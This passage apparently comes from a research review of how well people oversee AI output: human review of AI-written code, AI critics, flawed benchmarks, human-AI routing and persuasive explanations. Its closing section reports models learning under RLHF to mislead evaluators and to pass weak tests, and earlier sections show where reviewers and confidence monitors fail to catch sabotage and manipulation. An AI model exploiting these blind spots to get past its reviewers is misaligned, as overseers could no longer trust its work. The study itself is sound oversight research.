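How far these models outperform their reviewers depends on the work. The evidence is clearest for short, self-contained programs, where OpenAI's models found more bugs in 2024 than the programmers it paid to look for them. The evidence is much weaker for large, old systems. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI submitted about 44% more pull requests in code collections created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. These figures do not show whether the code was correct. The experiments on human reviewers did not compare the reviewers' own work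 with the AI's, so they do not measure the AI's lead.

### Judging assertions written by a language model

Some researchers have proposed that people check AI-written code by reading a few assertions about it instead of the whole program. This only works if people can tell a correct assertion from a wrong one. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers.

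Each programmer judged about ten assertions, each about the result of a short, correct function. The programmer also saw the function and a description of what it should do. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions. The errors in the wrong assertions were the models' own, but the researchers showed wrong assertions about half the time, so that proportion doesn't measure how often the models make such errors.

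The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, and was no higher when they were right. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who did better.

One function returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1]. The wrong assertion gave the answer as [1, 1], so a correct program would have failed it. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it. For another function, match_parens, 82% rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the correct one. For both functions, most programmers gave the same verdict whether the assertion was right or wrong, so they were probably reacting to something else, such as how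 plausible it looked.

The programmers caught 49.0% of the errors and wrongly rejected 26.1% of the correct assertions, a ratio of about 1.9. By the break-even formula, a team would therefore do better to accept every assertion than to act on the programmers' verdicts once about 65% of the assertions are correct. If 90% were correct, the verdicts would be right about 71% of the time. Current models probably exceed 65% on functions this simple, though programmers might reject fewer assertions if they knew that most were correct.

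Accepting a wrong assertion may do more harm than rejecting a correct one, because a wrong assertion can send programmers looking for a bug that doesn't exist, while a wrongly rejected one may only need rewriting. When 90% of the assertions are correct, review at these rates is worthwhile if accepting a wrong assertion does at least 4.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, not counting the reviewers' time.

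Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were accurate, perhaps because an accurate comment on a wrong assertion only repeats the error. Programmers who saw comments that left out part of the assertion were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who saw no comment, yet they were more confident. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only relative to accurate comments.

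Programmers took longer to catch a wrong assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one by mistake (97 seconds). Kaufman and Murali then asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. Many compared the assertion with the description piece by piece, which works well for finding a missing requirement. Looking for an input on which the assertion fails is a more reliable way to find a subtle error, but the programmers mostly did this to confirm a suspicion they already had. They relied on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments and got seven of those wrong.

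The experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison, so it does not show that the programmers trusted the assertions because an AI had written them. Faulty logic may simply be harder to recognise than sound logic.

### Reviewing code labelled as AI-written

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (June 2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to test the effect of an AI label on code review. They planted faults in code that people had written before ChatGPT existed and asked 32 software practitioners to review four files of about 77 lines each. They labelled some passages as the output of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, and included the instruction it had supposedly received. The same passages appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

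Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line one. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length on labelled and unlabelled code, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as equally thorough reading. Several participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many planted faults the participants found. An earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, so the extra time may have helped. Participants may also have spent that time reading the label, which 14 of them used in their review. Some of the 14 checked whether the code did what the instruction asked.

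Two larger experiments found no effect of an AI label on reviewers' judgments. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Saying that the author had used AI did not change the ratings, but the engineers rated the same code higher when they thought a senior engineer had written it. Some left no comments on code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers started requiring at least one.

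In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether they would accept a proposed change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label again made no clear difference, but that developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. If that result holds more widely, reviewers will miss the most errors in the code that is hardest to check, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

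Reviewers say they are warier of AI-written code than these experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones. About 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. However, 55% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as enough evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code, and they relied less on tests for AI-written code. This is risky, because the programmers who judged assertions also reasoned about the code and missed half of the errors.

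### More code and fewer human comments

It is hard to tell from public records how carefully people review code written by agents, AI systems that carry out a whole task and submit the pull request themselves. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 such pull requests to popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About 61% had no recorded review.

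That figure partly reflects which projects use agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review. The counts also imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of those on people's pull requests. The remaining comments ranged from detailed criticism to a quick "looks good". Someone may still have reviewed a pull request that has no comments, because a programmer can read a change carefully and approve it without writing anything.

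*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measures how often someone other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in open-source AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had such a review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, but the rate fell below 30% among people running many agents at once. Results in this field depend heavily on which projects and agents researchers include. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using the same GitHub dataset disagree even about whether AI-written changes take more effort to review.

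He and colleagues had more complete records from the company they studied, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of pull requests merged into the software per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

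| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People did more reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading, and the extra reviewing consisted of quick approvals.

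This did not visibly harm the software. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same, and the share that reviewers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The code may have been as good as before, or the AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people now missed. But the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality when approval is easier to get, and programmers often repair a fault without reversing the change that caused it.

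The number of pull requests that fixed bugs also grew faster than the number of pull requests overall. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge in new faults.

### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that reads another model's output and points out problems. OpenAI had reason to want critics for code because it trained its models on people's ratings. If raters approve faulty code, training can teach a model to write wrong programs that look convincing.

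In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers from the same pool then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, each caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

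McAleese and colleagues think the programmers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and sometimes because they did not know the software libraries involved. They also say that some people could surely have beaten the models. The planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural errors in the study, whereas the usual worry is that planted bugs are easier to find. But a person had already caught each of the natural errors, so the comparison left out errors that nobody notices.

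The models also raised many more false alarms than the programmers, reporting bugs that did not exist or flagging trivial issues. When programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so their main contribution was to remove bad criticism. At a given level of false alarms, the combination produced more complete critiques than the model alone, which makes this an example of complementarity.

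Critics can also point people to errors that others have missed. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, mostly on subjects other than code. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% in a separate check without critiques. The gap somewhat overstates how persuasive or insightful the critic was, because people saw critiques only for answers it had singled out.

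False alarms are still a problem for more recent models. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether each program met its written description. The table shows results for three of the models on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. The last column applies the break-even formula.

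| Model and what it had to write | Buggy programs caught | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy above which accepting everything is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 79% |
| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | 100% | 73.2% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 97.6% | 26.2% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict, explanation and fix | 99.4% | 36.0% | 73% |
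| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict only | 91.5% | 25.6% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, verdict, explanation and fix | 94.5% | 34.1% | 73% |

Asking a model to explain and repair the code led it to catch a few more bugs but reject many more correct programs. On another set of problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of the correct programs even when asked only for a verdict.

With the simplest instructions, these models rejected correct programs about as often as Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected correct assertions, but caught about twice as many errors. Both studies used HumanEval problems, but the comparison between people and models is not fair because the tasks were different and the bugs in the programs were planted. Newer models that can run the code may do much better.

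In almost half of the wrongful rejections, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that was not in the description. A person judging these criticisms faces much the same problem as before, because the criticisms are also AI output. An input that makes the program fail would be far easier to check than a general complaint. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's suggested fix through tests, so that the decision does not rest on the model's judgment alone.

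### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be wrong. Developers long compared coding models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to repair the software, and the repair counts as successful if it passes the tests. Human programmers screened the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that models often failed. The Decoder reports the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose many points for code that worked. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. OpenAI concluded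 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Flawed tests distort the comparison between a model and its reviewers. Suppose a model passes the tests on 80% of problems, and half of its failures are correct solutions that the tests wrongly rejected. If every solution that passed is correct, the model's real accuracy is 90%, and the break-even ratio is 9 instead of 4. A reviewer who rejects every change that fails a test would reject 100 correct solutions in every 1,000 problems, and these would be recorded as errors caught.

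Faulty programs can also pass tests that leave out the cases that matter. Kaufman and Murali describe an assertion for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The assertion checks the result only when the function returns true, so a program that always returned false would pass. The reviewer has to check the tests as well as the code, and if a model wrote both, the same misunderstanding may appear in each.

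## Question answering: where people are right and the model is wrong

In question-answering experiments, people and a model usually answer the same questions separately, and researchers score both against an answer key. The results show how often people are right when the model is wrong, and whether anyone can predict which questions those will be.

Researchers study this subject partly because they worry about supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts judge the results only at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified first test, which used answer keys in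 place of the experts. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model about either exam questions or 5,000-word stories that they had only five minutes to read.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, to ask about each option in a fresh conversation, and to ask for quotations they could look up in the story. However, the results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real supervisors do not. *Steering LLMs via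 Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, still uses this design, with non-experts directing a model that writes software.

### A stronger model and 1,886 questions

Xu and colleagues tested what people could add to a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. They took 1,886 questions from nine datasets, favouring those on which AI does much better than laypeople. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions without help from GPT-5-mini, with three to five people answering each one. Xu and colleagues left one dataset out of the combined results because the model got 98.3% of it right.

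The table gives the results for the remaining 952 test questions. The last column shows the best result from a rule that chose between the two answers by confidence.

| Dataset | Task | People (majority) | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Look up facts | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Understand long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Puzzles and reasoning | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
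| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spot a manipulative chatbot | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spot sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spot a chatbot promoting falsehoods | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points amounts to four questions, three of them in FACTS Search, whereas perfect choices would have added 8.9 points.

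If people had overruled the model whenever they disagreed with it, they would have corrected about 29% of its errors but made about 40% of its correct answers wrong, far short of the break-even ratio.

### Why choosing by confidence failed

Routing means deciding, question by question, whether to use the model's answer or a person's. The simplest rule accepts the model's answer if its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise asks people. The change in accuracy is:

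share of questions sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

The rule helps only if people do better than the model on the questions where the model is unsure. It isn't enough for the model to do badly on them.

To measure the model's confidence, Xu and colleagues had it answer each question 20 times and give a confidence level each time. They took the most common answer and averaged the confidence levels given with it. They then used 40% of the questions to calibrate these averages, adjusting them so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

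A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for routing. On the three deception datasets, all 39 confidence measures that Xu and colleagues tried had an AUC of about 0.5, so they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. Recalibration could not fix this because the confidence contained no information about which answers were wrong.

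Across the whole benchmark, the best measure scored about 0.8, so the model's confidence gave some indication of which questions were hard for it. But these questions were also hard for people. On the 122 test questions with the lowest confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 35.2% of the time. Sending all of these questions to people would have slightly lowered accuracy, and the rules used the model's answer for at least 93% of the full test set.

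Some differences between people and the model looked more promising. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that only people got right needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced, while those that only the model got right required chaining several facts. In Hidden Agenda, people noticed a chatbot trying to get a researcher's email address, while the model detected suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing questions by type, but they found these patterns by reading a small number of disagreements after the fact.

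An overlapping team has since tried routing by content. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared 416 people's answers to 3,957 questions with those of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. This routing found more of the cases where people could correct the model than one confidence-based method did, but it also overrode more of the model's correct answers.

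Routing had a better chance in this study than in the earlier one, because people (62.5%) were nearly as accurate as Sonnet (65.3%). People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. But routing still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, even when Shi and colleagues picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

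### Fact-checking, where routing worked

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports more success with a single task. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The AI searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, against 80.6% for the human raters' majority verdict.

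On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the order reversed, with people right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Those sentences were 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people raised accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which slightly inflates the gain, but a range of nearby thresholds also raised accuracy.

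Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its verdict, raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. By a later round, the raters' individual accuracy had risen with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than people working alone. Routing still reached 90.3% when the raters had no help.

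Fact-checking may suit routing because an ordinary person can look up a claim that the AI is unsure about, whereas a layperson has no equally simple way to settle a chemistry problem. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this explanation, though the sample is tiny. On the 20 FACTS Search questions the model was least certain about, people were right 45% of the time and the model 30%.

### Showing people the model's best two answers

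Xu and colleagues also tried to raise people's accuracy on the 122 questions where the model had low confidence. In one version of the experiment, 46 participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions that the model had answered correctly. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on those questions, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions the model got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

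Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. The evidence is suggestive at best, because people did no worse on the model's errors than they had without help, and the 12-point difference between the two gains could be due to chance. With help, a group's majority answer improved only from 35.2% to 38.5%, and routing with this help again reached 69.3% on the full test set.

Shi and colleagues found clearer signs of harm. They showed people three answers from Sonnet in random order, without marking its top answer. In another version, Gemini split the question into parts and people reviewed or completed the answers. The table compares the majority answers with those the two models gave on their own. The middle column is calculated from the published accuracies.

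| Condition | Right where the model was wrong | Wrong where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% |
| Parts answered by Gemini | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% |

With either kind of help, people correctly answered far fewer of the questions the model had gotten wrong. Gemini's help still raised overall accuracy, because people made fewer mistakes on the questions Gemini had answered correctly. Offering alternative answers did not solve this problem. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time.

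Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to establish cause, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. On some datasets, the models could also search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so participants sometimes saw worse answers than the models gave alone.

### Splitting questions into subtasks

In Xu and colleagues' other form of help, GPT-5-mini broke each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could change its answers to the rest. The model then combined all the subtask answers into a final answer.

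This worked best for questions that consist of separate lookups. Accuracy on the low-confidence FACTS Search questions rose from 45% to 55%. Accuracy on QuALITY rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone also scored 62.5% and had passed almost none of the subtasks to people, so the improvement probably came from the model's work rather than from sharing the work with people.

On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 50% to 8.3%, or from six correct answers to one in a sample of only 12 questions. Many of the questions required weighing several technical constraints together. In some cases the model answered every subtask confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion, without ever requesting human input.

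On the deception datasets, all 17 final answers were wrong. In one conversation, a chatbot posing as a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, including weed removal and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously, so the participants never had the chance to say that it was. A reviewer who sees only the parts of a problem that the AI rates as uncertain can catch only the errors in those parts.

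These results, like the others from this study, are uncertain. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points. They tested only one model, and it may have seen some of the public questions in training. Participants could use the web and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so some of their answers may partly reflect another model's. That could have made their mistakes more like GPT-5-mini's. The participants were all laypeople, who lack the knowledge that many of the questions require.

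### Specialists judging answers in their own field

GPQA, a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues designed to be hard to solve with a web search, shows how much specialist knowledge matters. Specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, despite having web access and spending an average of more than half an hour per question. The Diamond subset keeps questions that specialists tended to get right and the others tended to get wrong.

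Individual participants in Xu and colleagues' study scored 38.3% on Diamond questions, slightly above the skilled non-specialists. Access to AI tools might explain this. The right answer was also always listed first, which would help anyone inclined to choose the first plausible option, though Xu and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

GPT-5-mini's 68.2% is well below the best scores, such as the roughly 92% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Comparing the 92% with the specialists' 65% would be misleading, because the 65% covers the full set of questions. GPQA also does not test whether a specialist who sees a model's wrong answer would reject it.

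Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, came closer to that question by asking 45 scientists to judge criticisms of research papers in their own subfields. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI systems. For each criticism, the scientists decided whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and then whether the evidence was sufficient.

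GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI systems could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average, which may have helped the AI systems avoid weak criticisms. Even so, the AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated reviewer. In most of these mistakes, they lacked information about a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems.

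The scientists could explain these faults in detail, but the study cannot show what share of faulty criticisms they caught, because their own judgments determined which criticisms were correct. Any faulty criticism that fooled them was counted as a good one.

Specialists may also notice faults that other people miss. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), examiners for Poland's National Appeal Chamber found citations of non-existent provisions in AI-written judgments that could look professional to a non-expert. However, the models performed poorly on this task, so the examiners were not checking a system that outperformed them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested a system that answered questions about research by probing particular abilities and paying close attention to numbers, tables and figures. They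 were also willing to revise their first judgments, which is useful when the model may be right.

### Errors in the answer key

If a model is more accurate than the experts who wrote the answer key, some of its answers will be marked wrong because the key is wrong. Flawed software tests cause the same problem when they reject working code.

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the answer key is wrong on five, with the two kinds of error unrelated. Marking the model against the key will produce about ten recorded errors, and about half of them will be correct answers. If the model is only 70% accurate, the same key produces three or four false errors among more than 30. As the model improves, mistakes in the key therefore account for a larger share of its recorded errors. A specialist who shares the key writer's misconception will also get credit for rejecting a correct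 answer.

Answer keys made by experts can still contain mistakes. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and other experts checked them. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found that about one problem in 20 needed correcting.

A later AI-assisted review found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before correcting the scores. It released the corrected version on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 problems, 12 fewer than before. The share may have risen because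 people found more errors or because the later figure includes less serious ones.

The experts' second reviews had suggested an error rate of about 5%, so the experts probably missed most of the faults. When a model disagreed with the original key, an expert who sided with the key could easily have been wrong. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that models' scores rose after the corrections but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

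Other expert work contains mistakes too. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) identified an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per published AI paper, more than half of them mathematical. Many questions also have no single right answer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long written answers about cancer research papers and found that the models' answers resembled each expert's about as much as the experts' answers resembled one another. If one expert's answers had been used as the answer key, a second expert would have seemed to make about as many errors as the model.

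Rechecking only the questions where the model's answer differs from the answer key would catch many right answers that had been marked wrong. But it would miss questions where both are wrong in the same way, so the model's score could end up too high. Checking every answer with AI avoids that bias, but the AI checker may make the same mistakes as the model, and people still have to decide which of its objections are right.

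## Explanations that make wrong answers harder to reject

Asking an AI system to explain its answer may help a reviewer who cannot redo the work, because a false premise or a bad step in the explanation could reveal that the answer is wrong. But explanations also make answers more persuasive, and language models can write fluent explanations for wrong answers too.

An explanation here means the supporting detail that comes with an answer. It doesn't necessarily describe how the system reached the answer, although people often assume it does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its responses to show, at least roughly, how it had arrived at its answers.

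An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it makes a wrong answer easier to refute. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a train journey takes five hours. If it adds that the train leaves at 9:10 and arrives at 13:10, anyone can see the error, because those times are four hours apart. Adding instead that the line is slow and crosses mountains would make the answer sound better but no easier to test. Consistent with this, Vasconcelos et al. found, in an exploratory result, less over-reliance when explanations made mistakes easier to notice.

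An explanation that only persuades makes a reviewer reject fewer outputs without improving the ratio in the break-even formula. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs has a ratio of 8. If a persuasive explanation makes this reviewer half as likely to reject any output, right or wrong, the rates fall to 20% and 2.5%, and the ratio is still 8. With a 90% accurate AI, the reviewer then lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point instead of half a point, but catches half as many errors. More persuasion of this kind can at best bring accuracy up to the AI's own. An explanation that raised the correction rate to 60% without causing more wrongful overrides would raise the ratio to 12, and the reviewer would then improve any system with an accuracy below about 92%.

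### Fluent explanations of false claims

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, trying to fool readers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was given ten relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. The researchers did not plant ChatGPT's errors.

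Five groups of 16 workers each saw different material. The table gives their accuracy, split by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict.

| What the workers saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

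Explanations raised workers' overall accuracy to 74%, about the same as the passages did (73%), and workers needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. Workers with explanations caught 35% of its errors and rejected 13% of its correct verdicts, a ratio of 2.7. Because ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, that ratio had to exceed about 3.5 for their rejections to improve on accepting every verdict, so they would have done better to accept them all.

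The workers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones. Many said an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. The figures for wrong explanations are rough because each group made only about 70 such judgments.

After their think-aloud study, Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 308 people answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers inserted these errors and generated explanations for them by asking ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

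| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without any support, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept both kinds of answer. The increase looks smaller for wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases.

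Participants rated how well Theta justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was correct (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% when it came with no support to 28% when it came with an explanation.

Both experiments tested laypeople on general knowledge. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions also got no overall benefit from plain-English comments. There is less evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that a chatbot's fluent, confident language increases automation bias among clinicians, but found no study that tested this directly.

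### Training a model for approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings more often. If a wrong answer is rated as highly as a right one, the training reinforces both equally.

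Suppose a model cannot solve a certain kind of question, and evaluators approve 30% of its clumsy wrong answers and 75% of its polished ones. At first, 20% of the wrong answers are polished, so 39% of all the wrong answers pass. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate, about 80% of the wrong answers are polished after three rounds, and 66% pass. Training favours whatever evaluators approve, so it selects for the errors they tend to miss, even if the model has no information about them and no aim of deceiving them.

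*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in practice. Earlier researchers had instructed or deliberately trained models to mislead people, whereas Wen and colleagues used ordinary training methods. They call their work the first systematic study of models learning to mislead people when no one intended it.

For question answering, they used passages from the QuALITY dataset, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained one version with a task-specific reward based on people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward based on the preferences of chatbot users. They then gave 35 experienced readers the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words),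 far more than most people can read carefully in that time.

For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers based the reward on how the students tested programs. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. That reward predicted the students' verdicts better than the program's correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49).

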